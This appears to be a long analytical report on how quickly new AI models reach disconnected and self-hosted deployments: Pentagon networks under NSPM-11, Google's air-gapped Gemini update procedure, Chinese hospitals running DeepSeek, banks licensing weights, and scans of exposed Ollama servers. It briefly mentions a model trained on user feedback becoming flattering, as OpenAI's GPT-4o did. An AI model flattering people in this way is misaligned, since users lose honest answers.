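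GenAI.mil does show how quickly people adopt a model once it is available. Michael put the Department's AI users at 80,000 in December 2025. The platform passed one million unique users after two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, and 1.3 million by the start of May. In June, DefenseScoop (2026) quoted Michael saying that one and a half million people were using AI "every day". He was probably describing everyone who had ever tried it, because the official total of unique users was only 1.7 million at the end of August. Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the platform had more than two million users in a single week in late September.

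Update lag measures only a model's age, and a recent model can still be less useful on a government network than outside it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil offered no programming interface and could not work inside an email inbox.

### NSPM-11: no delay, and no change without approval

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a directive on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Two of its requirements seem to conflict. Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", but they must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

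Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. Trump said the purpose was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use, so the White House evidently still saw a gap in June.

The demand for control came out of the dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads it as a ban on kill switches, punishable by cancellation of the contract. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), he argues that the administration treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements rather than a trade-off.

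The two demands are compatible for upgrades, at least. A new set of weights is about as material a modification as there can be, so a company may not push one into a military system on its own, the way OpenAI did to ChatGPT's users in April 2025. It has to offer the new version and wait for approval, as with Claude Gov, though NSPM-11 calls for a short wait. The military therefore uses a fixed model for some weeks or months, then jumps to a much newer one. If Hegseth's target were met, each new model would arrive a month after its public release.

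The Department would find it harder to keep updating its models in steps if commercial models began to learn every day, as Patel expects. A 30-day deadline has to run from a release date, and a model that changes daily would have a new release date every day. The Department could take a snapshot every month and spend 30 days approving it, but its copy would then be 30 to 60 days behind the public model, and the testing would never end. It could instead approve a stream of small changes in advance, which would shorten the delay but give up most of the control that NSPM-11 is meant to secure.

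It is unclear how strictly agencies will apply the control clause. The directive tells them to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to interfere, which sounds like a technical condition, but it lets them do so "through contractual clauses or other means", and a contract can forbid a company to use a capability it still has. This matters for OpenAI, which says it can enforce its limits on military use partly by keeping control of its safety systems and supplying its models through the cloud, according to NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*. That would leave OpenAI with more influence over a running system than Anthropic had over Claude once it was delivered. Neither side has published the terms that determine whether OpenAI could change a filter without asking.

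### A fleet with its own centre

A single approval can switch many users to a new model. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), all the US combatant commands use Maven, and the Department's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a single office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, has overseen Maven since a March 2026 memo. When the Department decided to stop using Claude, it could move all of Maven's work to other models while other classified systems were still changing over.

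A large classified network is effectively a separate fleet. Its own operator can change every copy of a model on it, so old copies don't have to be replaced one by one. An upgrade arrives late, but it reaches the whole network at about the same time. If AI ability jumps suddenly, such a network adds a second, smaller jump some weeks or months after the main one.

The Pentagon has several classified fleets. The intelligence agencies' Top Secret cloud is separate from Maven. The Army has its own tool, CamoGPT, which can process classified information on the military's Secret-level network, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Mapes wants to extend GenAI.mil to IL6 and IL7. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered agencies to start joint exchanges of data and models that several closed networks can reach, which would make it easier to move an approved model between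 them. The classified fleets also have fewer users than the unclassified one. Michael said in March that Google's AI agents would start on unclassified networks "because that's where most of the users are", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026).

A fleet of models with its own centre could in principle also learn from its users' combined work. In his January memo, Hegseth calls for feedback from users within days and for updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The Department might be able to do this with the open-source models in the May agreements, since it could retrain them without going back to the maker. But secrecy is an obstacle even inside the network. William Chappell, who led Microsoft's Top Secret project, told Manson that the model was deliberately static, so that it could not learn from one person's questions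 "and then somehow reveal that information". A model that learned from every analyst's work might give one analyst what another was not allowed to share, so an intelligence agency that pooled this work would have to keep its own staff's secrets from one another.

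## Gemini in disconnected data centres: how an update is carried in

Google publishes instructions for carrying software across an air gap, so outsiders can follow in some detail a process that the Pentagon mostly keeps secret. The instructions are for Google Distributed Cloud, a set of Google's cloud services that runs on machines outside Google's data centres. Its air-gapped form is "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*. On 27 August 2025, Google made its Gemini models generally available on it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025).

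### What the customer gets, and who runs it

Google first surveys the site's space, power and cooling, then designs the system. A hardware company delivers the machines already fitted into racks. An isolated site cannot download anything, so someone has to bring the software in on a portable drive, along with an offline copy of the manuals, as Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* explains. At launch, Google offered Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is small and fast, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Customers could also run Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, or models from elsewhere.

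Google, a partner company or both can operate the system for the customer, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. One partner, Cirrascale, offers to host air-gapped Gemini on its own infrastructure, so a disconnected Gemini does not have to be on the customer's premises. If Google's employees operate a site, they can install an update there by hand, whereas Anthropic has nobody on the Department of War's networks who could do this. But Google cannot change all its air-gapped sites at once from its headquarters, because somebody has to carry the new software into each one.

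SiliconANGLE names five early adopters: three Singaporean government bodies (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency), the Japanese telecoms company KDDI, and Liquid C2, a cloud and security company. Google's *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, April 2026) quotes the head of Samsung SDS as saying that Gemini on the platform had improved the company's manufacturing. Neither source separates air-gapped customers from connected ones. The Singaporean official whom Google quoted at launch was still describing what Gemini "will allow" his agency to do, so the names are better evidence of who wanted the product than of how much anyone uses it.

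US agencies are also potential customers. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) reports that the air-gapped product was authorised for Secret and Top Secret missions by April 2025.

### Keeping the weights secret on someone else's machine

Google does not publish Gemini's weights, but an air-gapped site must hold a full copy of them. Google protects that copy with confidential computing, in which the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted while it runs. An administrator can send Gemini prompts and read its answers, but cannot read the weights. SiliconANGLE reports that the platform supports confidential computing on both the main processors and the AI chips.

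Encrypting the weights is of little use if someone can swap in altered software that leaks them. The usual defence is remote attestation, where the processor signs a report of the software it has loaded and a server elsewhere checks the report before trusting the machine. Google uses remote attestation in the connected version of the product, and it needs a constant internet connection there. An air-gapped site would need its own checking server or would have to rely on the hardware Google supplies. There seems to be no public account of which Google chose. If someone inside the site tried to break the protection, Google could not see the attempt over a network.

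### One update, step by step

Google's fullest public instructions are for the air-gapped appliance, a portable version of the system for use in the field. The racks in a data centre are more complicated to upgrade, but their software also arrives by download, portable drive and integrity check. For the appliance, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* sets out the following procedure:

1. **Packaging and signing.** Google puts the new release in a private online storage area. It contains the software, a disc image for starting the machine and a list of the components, each with a digital signature. To make a signature, Google computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key.
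2. **Download and first check.** An operator downloads the release to a laptop that has internet access. The laptop uses Google's public key to check the signature on the downloading program, and runs that program only if the signature is valid.
3. **Transfer.** The operator copies everything to a USB drive and carries it to a machine inside the air gap.
4. **Second check.** That machine repeats the signature check before it unpacks the files. The operator then confirms that the version number is the expected one.
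5. **Permission.** The operator signs in and requests several administrative roles, such as the right to start an upgrade and the right to manage stored software.
6. **Installation.** A single command tests whether the machine and its storage are ready, copies the new software into a local library, and upgrades the management software, services, operating systems, network switch and storage. It waits for each stage to finish before it starts the next.

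A valid signature shows that the software came from Google and that nobody altered it on the way. It does not show that the software is harmless, because a maker that hid harmful behaviour in a new model, as the US government feared Anthropic might, would still sign it.

For the larger installations, Google Cloud's *gdcloud organizations upgrade* lists commands that start an upgrade, report its progress and roll back some of the components. Operators can therefore undo at least part of a bad update without asking Google. But they have to notice the problem themselves, and can't learn of it from the reactions of millions of users.

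A recent fix from Google also makes small updates easier to carry by letting operators download only the files that differ from the previous release, according to *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 hotfixes*. This helps with changes like the same release's fix to the software that runs Gemini. It would probably help much less with a new Gemini model, because most of the weights would be different.

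### Who sets the timetable

Google Cloud's *Software support and deprecation policy* requires operators at the site to install each new feature release or minor version, such as 1.16 after 1.15, within 60 days of publication, with a grace period of up to 120 days. They should install patches, the smaller fixes in between, as soon as possible.

Each organisation that uses the system chooses one maintenance window for patches and another for minor versions. The example window in Google Cloud's *Overview of Upgrade API* is six hours on the first Sunday of the month. Some new features also have to wait for an outside body to accredit them, and Google Cloud warns users of the appliance that a finished feature can therefore be unavailable to them.

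A site can skip patches but not minor versions. When version 1.16.1 came out on 5 June 2026, operators still on 1.14.7 or earlier had to apply their outstanding fixes, upgrade to 1.15.1 and then install 1.16.1. Upgrading directly would fail, according to Google Cloud (2026). Falling behind therefore makes the next upgrade harder. This gives a busy site a reason to keep up, but it may also tempt a site that is already late to delay again.

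Google supports each minor version for one year from publication, so a site that takes the full 120 days to install a version gets only about eight months of support. When the year ends, Google stops supplying security patches, although it may keep the old software available for a while so that customers can upgrade from it. Google cannot enforce the 120-day limit remotely on a disconnected system. As with Anthropic's usage policy, it has to rely on the contract, unless its own staff operate the system.

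### How old is the Gemini inside the gap?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro for general use in its public cloud on 17 June 2025 and offered them to air-gapped customers 71 days later. GPT-4 took 415 days to reach the US intelligence cloud, but that figure counts the days until the service went live, while Google's counts only the days until customers could order the models. An existing customer who took another 120 days to install the new release would have started using Gemini 2.5 Flash 191 days after the public did.

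After the launch, the record of which Gemini versions reached air-gapped systems is much less complete. Google's release notes for air-gapped versions 1.15.2, 1.16.1 and 1.16.2, all from 2026, list security fixes and new storage features but no Gemini version. An undated fix for the older 1.14.12 release adds a billing code for Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.14.12 hotfixes*. The public cloud had Gemini 3.5 Flash by early June, according to Google Cloud's *Featured Gemini models*, and Gemini 3.6 Flash on 21 July, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The table compares the air-gapped and public cloud records on the same dates.

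| Date | Air-gapped release | Gemini version named | Newest Flash model in the public cloud | Update lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2025 | first general release of Gemini | 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro | 2.5 Flash | 71 days |
| 5 June 2026 | 1.16.1 | none | 3.5 Flash | 353 days, if still 2.5 Flash |
| 27 July 2026 | 1.16.2 | none | 3.6 Flash | 405 days, if still 2.5 Flash |

Google's documentation for air-gapped customers is a poor guide to which models they have. In June 2026, ten months after Gemini had gone on sale, Google Cloud's *Available Generative AI models* listed two models that turn text into numerical vectors for searching, but no Gemini models. Google may well have supplied newer versions without putting them in the notes. Sambi wrote in April 2026 that the "latest Gemini Flash models" were joining the connected product and that air-gapped customers already had support, but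 he gave no version number. If he meant the newest public model, the lag that spring may have been only weeks. So 71 days is the only firm figure, and a lag of more than a year is possible but unproven.

Old models also last longer in air-gapped deployments, where a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, will not change until an operator replaces it. In the public cloud, Google retires models on fixed dates (it gave one version of Gemini 1.5 Flash exactly a year) and offers names that always point to the latest stable version, as Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* describes. On 1 December 2026, Google announced that it would automatically reroute requests for Gemini 2.5 models on its hosted service to different models, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

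### The connected version

Google also sells a connected form of Gemini, which has been in preview since September 2025. The customer buys a Google-certified Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, and a Google technician installs the software on site. Google then manages it over the internet.

Customers cannot refuse updates to the underlying platform. They can choose a maintenance window, and Google then installs each update 48 hours after announcing it, according to Google Cloud's guidance on availability. Google may also install emergency upgrades outside the window. An air-gapped operator, by comparison, has 60 to 120 days to install an update.

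The connection also gives Google a means of control. According to Google Cloud, the server must regularly exchange a signal with Google for remote attestation, and if the signal stops for more than 30 minutes, the machines running Gemini shut down until it returns. Other software on the platform can run for up to seven days without a connection. Google could presumably withdraw Gemini from such a site by declining to renew its attestation. Anthropic could not carry out this kind of remote shutdown on a Claude model it had delivered.

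A connection does not guarantee a recent model. In June 2026 the only model Google listed for this server was Gemini 2.5 Flash, by then a year old, and the product's release notes had no entry after the first preview on 3 September 2025. Sambi's announcement of newer Flash models concerned a different generation of NVIDIA chips, so customers with that hardware may have had newer models. Still, Google left an old model on the list for months even though it could update the platform within days. Some of the lag at air-gapped sites probably has the same cause, which is that Google has to prepare and test each Gemini model for hardware outside its own data centres before anyone can carry it in.

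### Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon

Oracle leaves more of the work to the customer. Its Isolated Region is an air-gapped cloud for defence and intelligence agencies, and the customer's or a partner's staff run it after Oracle trains them. Oracle (2026) estimates a customer needs about 50 staff at first and about a year to build the site. Oracle delivers update packages either separately from the network, as Google does with a USB drive, or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway that lets approved files pass between networks of different security levels. The staff then install the packages, which Oracle says will happen infrequently. In its datasheet, Oracle says the service "can include" frontier models but names none, so the lag can't be worked out from it.

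Microsoft and Amazon both run isolated cloud regions for US agencies, and Microsoft's 2024 GPT-4 service ran in one of them. Microsoft also sells Azure Local, which customers can run on their own premises without a connection. According to TechTarget, however, Microsoft had no proprietary frontier model to offer on customers' premises in April 2025. Neither company seems to publish a list of the model versions on its disconnected systems and when each arrived.

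### Training a model inside the gap

A site using any of these products can wait for its supplier to deliver a better model. Palantir and NVIDIA announced an alternative on 30 June 2026. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that US agencies can take NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models into an air-gapped system, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. The agencies can continue refining the models with new data and feedback from live operations.

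Gemini's customers can already add local knowledge in a more limited way. Shirodkar recommends retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

Local training changes the weights. Suppose an agency that inspects food factories uses Nemotron to draft its reports, and the system saves each draft with the inspector's corrections. Each month, engineers train the model further on these pairs using the agency's own chips, test the new version and put it into service. Cursor improves its programming model in much the same way, but here the data, the training and the new weights all stay within the agency. The model gets better at drafting inspection reports without an update from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA learns nothing from the improvement.

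Such an agency often could not share the improvement even if it wanted to, because weights trained on secret reports may have to stay secret too.

Mitchell names no agency that has done this and gives no results, so how well it works in practice is unknown. The gains may be modest, because a single agency has far less data than a company that serves millions of users, and it needs spare chips and skilled engineers for the training. It also has to catch its own mistakes. If it trains on its staff's feedback, it could end up with a flattering model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and have nobody outside to point out the problem.

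When a better Nemotron comes out, the agency also has to carry in the new model and repeat the training with its saved examples, because its adjustments to the old weights will not generally fit the new ones. Until the training is finished, staff must choose between the older model, which has been trained on their work, and a more capable one that has not. Some agencies will keep the old model because its local training worked well, and their update lag will grow.

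## Hospitals and banks that run models on their own machines

A disconnected Gemini site must wait for Google to prepare each new model. A hospital that uses open-weight models can download a new one free of charge on the day its developer publishes it, and run it on a server in its own building. Hundreds of Chinese hospitals did this in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January.

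The speed at which hospitals adopted DeepSeek's models worried some researchers. By early March 2025, at least 300 hospitals were using the models for diagnosis or to support medical decisions, according to South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). In April, Zeng and colleagues warned in the medical journal *JAMA* that the models sometimes produce convincing falsehoods, which could harm patients.

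### What the hospitals installed

Other counts range from nearly 90 hospitals to over 700. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (Chen and Miao, 2025) gives the lower count, which covers only large, specialised hospitals. The higher count is a round number from the newsletter China Innovation Watch.

*Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a narrower but more careful count, based on a search of the websites and official social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals up to late June 2025. The search found 58 DeepSeek deployments at 48 of the hospitals. The first dates from 10 February, 21 days after R1's release, which is within the Pentagon's 30-day target. A month later there were 37 deployments.

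The hospitals may have been quick partly because they tested little. Only 21 of the 58 announcements mentioned an assessment before deployment, 13 gave results, and none explained how the hospital had done the testing. Some hospitals may have tested their models without saying so, but they would probably have mentioned testing in announcements meant to impress the public.

The full R1 model has 671 billion weights. DeepSeek also published smaller *distilled* versions, trained to imitate the full model, that are cheaper to run but less capable. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare*, collected hospitals' announcements up to 20 March 2025. They looked at China's 20 top-ranked hospitals, six of which stated a model size, and at ten early adopters from outside that group.

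| Version of R1 | Top-20 hospitals running it | Other early adopters running it | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 671 billion weights | 5 | 2 | at least 2 million yuan |
| Distilled, 70 billion | 1 | 4 | 400,000 to 1 million yuan |
| Distilled, 32 billion | 1 | 5 | 100,000 to 300,000 yuan |

Two hospitals each ran two sizes of model, so they appear twice. The costs are rough estimates. Two of the study's authors work for a company that helped build one of the systems it describes. All ten of the other early adopters ran their models locally. Among the top 20, at least three used Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips.

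Most of the work was medical. Jiang and colleagues found 58 deployments. Hospitals intended 35 of them to help with diagnosis, 29 with clinical records, 28 with appointments and 23 with choosing treatments. A surgeon in Xiamen told Liao, Chen and Li (2025) that a routine progress note used to take 10 to 30 minutes and now took about five, including the time to check what DeepSeek had written.

Medical staff may not use a model that their hospital has installed. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. Of these, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% had never used it to write clinical documents. Respondents came from professional networks and online platforms, so the percentages may not hold for Chinese medical staff in general.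 Even so, the number of hospitals with DeepSeek probably overstates how much the model is used there.

### After R1

DeepSeek has published several better models since R1. V3.2 came out in December 2025 and V4 the following spring. Unsloth's guide to running the models, *DeepSeek-V4*, lists stronger editions of V4 from 31 July and 13 August 2026. A hospital that still runs R1 in December 2026 has a model more than 22 months old.

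Nobody seems to have measured how many hospitals have since replaced R1, added a second model or kept what they had. Both of the detailed studies stopped collecting data in the first half of 2025, and the nationwide survey, *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), dates from May of that year.

Leading hospitals seem to be adding models more than replacing them, judging by their announcements. Peking University Third Hospital started with the full R1, a distilled version and a model that also handles images. West China Hospital in Chengdu had built its own model with 72 billion weights by early 2025. By October 2026 its system combined more than 10 general models with over 50 specialised ones, according to China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026). A hospital with that many models has little reason to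 retire one as soon as a better one appears, so some hospitals may well keep running R1 alongside its successors.

A hospital can also become a supplier. Doctors at East Hospital in Shanghai led development of a medical model called Med-Go. China Daily reports that 46 community health centres and more than 30 major hospitals elsewhere now use it. If the Shanghai team maintains all those copies, the copies form a small fleet that no big AI company, including DeepSeek, controls.

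*The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito et al., 2026) describes a system that Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan put into service on 14 September 2026. It runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April, so the update lag was about five months. The model runs on one server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, inside a network that cannot connect to the outside. The team spent part of those five months comparing models and building software around the one it chose, unlike the Chinese hospitals that installed R1 within weeks.

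### Why a hospital keeps an old model

A hospital will learn little from medical exams about whether a newer model is better. According to *Performance stability despite iteration*, DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 1% lower on China's 2024 medical licensing exam than the older R1, which had already done very well. The Hokkaido team had the same difficulty with the Japanese exam. Kimi K2.6 scored 369 points on the text-only questions, and the two rival models scored 370 each. The team picked Kimi because it can read images and long documents, and leaves enough memory free for several people to use it at once.

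These exams don't measure much of what has improved. DeepSeek's V4 models are much better at *agentic* work, in which a model carries out a task in many steps using software tools. A hospital has to write its own tests to find out whether that helps its staff. The Hokkaido team wrote 180 questions about the hospital's documents and asked the model each one three times. It also ran 13 typical jobs, such as plotting data on patients' falls, four times each to see whether the model used the right tools. A successor to Kimi would need the same checks, and it might also need new instructions, since the team wrote the current ones in ordinary language and different models follow such instructions differently.

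An old model can remain useful if it has access to good documents. Kimi answered 10.7% of the 180 questions correctly without the hospital's documents, and 97.2% when it could search them and run calculations on them. If a guideline changes, the staff replace a file and the model reads the new version the next time somebody asks, so its answers can keep up with hospital policy for years without new weights. But Enda and colleagues tested only one model this way, and an older one might be worse at searching. Medical knowledge that is only in the weights also goes out of date. Lv and colleagues write that DeepSeek supports real-time learning, but a downloaded copy of R1 does not learn from the patients it helps to treat.

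A model is even harder to replace when it is connected to other software. The Xiamen hospital linked DeepSeek to its patient records and to its anaesthesia, radiology and heart-monitoring systems, and a new model could go wrong with any of them. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai had 186 core systems on its internal network alone, according to China Innovation Watch. At Hokkaido the model is not yet connected to the patient records, so doctors have to export data and attach it by hand. The team is now building that connection, which will make the model more useful but harder to replace.

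Hardware bought for one model may not run the next. Lv and colleagues list a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory as enough for the 32-billion-weight version of R1. The smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, has 284 billion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 142 gigabytes, about six times what that card holds. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, specifies one Ascend server with eight chips. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* specifies two or four such servers for the larger V4-Pro, depending on their generation. A hospital that bought one of these servers can upgrade to Flash but not to Pro, and a hospital with one graphics card can't run either at a useful speed.

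The chips also need software that supports the new model. When V4 came out, the first version of vLLM for Ascend chips needed extra patches before V4-Flash could use tools properly. GitCode's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* (2026) advised against using those patches directly in live systems and later recommended a new release that included the missing functions. A cautious hospital with Huawei hardware would have waited for that release.

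All this takes staff: six members of Hokkaido's information division worked on deployment, the network and operations, in addition to the university researchers who designed the system. A county hospital is unlikely to have comparable staff to spare. Lv and colleagues recommend distilled models for smaller hospitals partly because they are easier to maintain, and a hospital that chose R1 for this reason may be slow to replace it.

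### What speeds up replacement

The three models that the Hokkaido team compared all carry the MIT licence or a variant of it, which lets a hospital download, use and modify them without paying the developer. When a better model comes out under such a licence, the hospital can try it on a spare machine over a weekend without renegotiating a contract.

Small models also improve quickly enough to partly make up for limited hardware. Unsloth reports that the 31 July edition of V4-Flash outperforms the preview version of V4-Pro, a model more than five times its size that DeepSeek had released that spring. A hospital that could not afford the servers for V4-Pro could therefore run a better model a few months later on the server it already had.

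Staff may also press for newer models. Nearly half of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed had used a large language model before, and anyone who uses a current hosted model at home will notice if the one at work is two years behind. Some staff will be tempted to paste patients' details into the better model, which gives hospitals a good reason to keep their own up to date. There is little evidence on how often pressure from staff leads to an upgrade.

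### Banks that license a maker's weights

Banks have more money than most hospitals, and some have bought access to commercial models that they can run themselves. HSBC announced a deal with the French company Mistral on 1 December 2025. The bank already had an AI platform for its staff and wanted to use Mistral's models for tasks such as translation and the analysis of long lending documents.

The agreement runs for several years and covers Mistral's commercial models, "including future developments", according to HSBC. The models run on the bank's own systems, and Reuters' *HSBC taps French start-up Mistral to supercharge generative-AI rollout* (2025) describes the arrangement as covering "future upgrades on a self-hosted basis". HSBC therefore has a right to newer models, but its announcement gives no timetable and does not specify who decides when to install one. The contract is not public.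 HSBC presumably decides, since the machines are its own, unless the contract sets a deadline for installing new versions, as Google does for its air-gapped customers.

HSBC pays for access to Mistral's next model whether or not it installs it, which removes one reason to delay. But the bank plans to use AI in credit decisions and in checks for fraud and money laundering. A faulty upgrade would do more damage there than in a translation tool, so HSBC may well update the model much later for some uses than for others. It also says it is continually assessing other companies' models, and could replace Mistral's altogether.

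In January 2025, Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) agreed to develop a system called North for Banking jointly with Cohere, a Canadian AI company, according to WatersTechnology's *RBC’s partnership with GenAI vendor Cohere begins to bear fruit*. The companies planned to connect it to RBC's internal platforms and to both companies' models, as Lexpert's *RBC and Cohere to develop genAI solution for financial services together* reported.

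RBC has the means to run such a system itself. Red Hat's *Royal Bank of Canada and Borealis AI announce new AI private cloud* describes a private cloud for AI that the bank had set up earlier, and Sacra's *Enterprise LLMs Chosen by Infrastructure Fit* lists RBC among the customers for whom Cohere installs models privately. Sacra's page is a brief summary, so it is weak evidence of where North for Banking runs. The terms on new versions are not public either. Cohere could not easily upgrade its part of a jointly developed system alone, because RBC would have to check that the new model still worked with its own.

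### Necessity, policy or choice

Almost all of these sites could technically get newer models. Hokkaido's closed network prevents Moonshot from changing Kimi, but the hospital's staff brought in one model and can bring in another. The small hospital with a single graphics card is the most limited, since it cannot run the newer DeepSeek models. The obstacle is money, though, and a newer small model from another developer might fit on its card.

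Most of the hospitals host their own models because of rules about patient data. According to *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, proprietary models that run in their makers' clouds usually fail to meet the requirement to keep medical data local. Lv and colleagues add that removing identifying details from patients' records is difficult, which makes it harder to send the records elsewhere. Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), in *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology*, also mention cost. Installing new weights doesn't require sending patient data out, so a hospital can obey these rules and still install the latest open-weight model each month.

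The hospital can therefore mostly choose when to upgrade next, within the limits of its budget and staff. The same is true of HSBC, and probably of RBC. The banks also seem to have had more choice about self-hosting than the hospital did, though they too have confidential data to protect.

The privacy rules have a more lasting effect on pooled learning, because they may keep a hospital's experience from reaching DeepSeek, much as secrecy does on the Pentagon's classified networks. Hospitals could still pool what they learn among themselves. Lv and colleagues suggest that regional hospitals send data to a shared centre within the health sector, which would train a model and return it for local use. The centre could then upgrade the models at all its member hospitals at once.

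## Open-weight models on privately run servers

Hospitals and banks usually have technical staff to maintain their models. The same open-weight models also run on home computers, small companies' servers and rented machines, where one person may have installed a model and never come back to it. Nobody can update these copies from outside. Their owners seldom need approval, so they can install a new release the day it appears or keep an old one for years.

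### From download to running model

A self-hoster downloads the weights, usually from Hugging Face or from the library that comes with Ollama, a free program for running language models locally. The file is often too big for the owner's chips. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. *Quantisation* shrinks the file by rounding the weights. At four bits, each weight can take only 16 values, and the model fits in a little over 4 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

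Someone other than the model's maker often does this conversion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that groups that repackage other developers' models had become distinct intermediaries between makers and users, and that three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads on Hugging Face. Many self-hosters probably get a new model only after one of these groups has converted it.

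Serving software such as Ollama or vLLM then loads the weights into memory and passes users' requests to the model. The software and the weights change separately. Ollama's Windows version has an automatic updater, according to the website Borecraft, but a newer Ollama still runs the model the owner chose.

Replacing the model takes one command and another download. The old model stays on the disk until the owner deletes it, and any program that requests it by name keeps getting it. An owner who relies on the label "latest" could also be running a model that is years out of date. In Ollama's library, for example, "llama3:latest" belongs to a generation that Meta released in April 2024, and later generations have their own names.

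Anyone who downloaded Llama 2 in 2023 can still run it. But once a company shuts down a hosted model, every request to it fails, as *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out. OpenAI scheduled six models, including GPT-4, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

Some owners keep an old model because it doesn't change. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) counted 20,575 research papers that used closed models from major providers. About a third of those papers used at least one model that its provider had shut down by June 2026. Nobody can rerun those experiments as they were, so a scientist who wants repeatable results is better off with a downloaded model.

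Self-hosters each decide when to upgrade, so they don't move together the way Maven's users did. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 6.3 million downloads in its first 60 days, of which 166,000, or less than 3%, came in the first week. Some of the later downloads were probably repeats by automated software, but the pattern fits many users adopting the model gradually, each making a separate decision.

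### Counting exposed Ollama servers

Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But if the owner changes one setting, or installs it in the usual way with Docker, a tool for packaging software, anyone on the internet may be able to reach it, and it doesn't require a password. Researchers can find such servers by scanning the internet, then retrieve a list of the models on each one.

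SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, published the largest survey of this kind, *Silent Brothers*, in January 2026 with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, they found 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. Of these hosts, 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared in more than 100 observations each and produced nearly 76% of all observations. About 5,000 capable hosts were online 87% of the time on average.

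The Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 model families ranked first, second and third under every weighting SentinelLABS used. The ranking is weak evidence of how old the models are, because Ollama's family labels describe a model's design. For example, Ollama labels some of DeepSeek's distilled R1 models as Qwen2 because DeepSeek built them from Alibaba's Qwen models. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the autumn, which suggests that owners add new models without removing old ones, as the leading Chinese hospitals also seem to do.

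In *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues at Nankai University in China report a similar survey, with daily scans from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 were live on the last day, and the median address appeared on five days. Home connections and rented machines often change address, so one server can be counted several times, and the totals from both surveys are much too high as estimates of how many servers run at once.

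Later counts are harder to compare. The security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November 2026, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

| Survey | Period | What it counted | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, reported January 2026 | every host seen at least once | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | every address seen at least once | 152,137 |
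| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | addresses live that day | 16,059 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | open servers in one scan | 7,675 |

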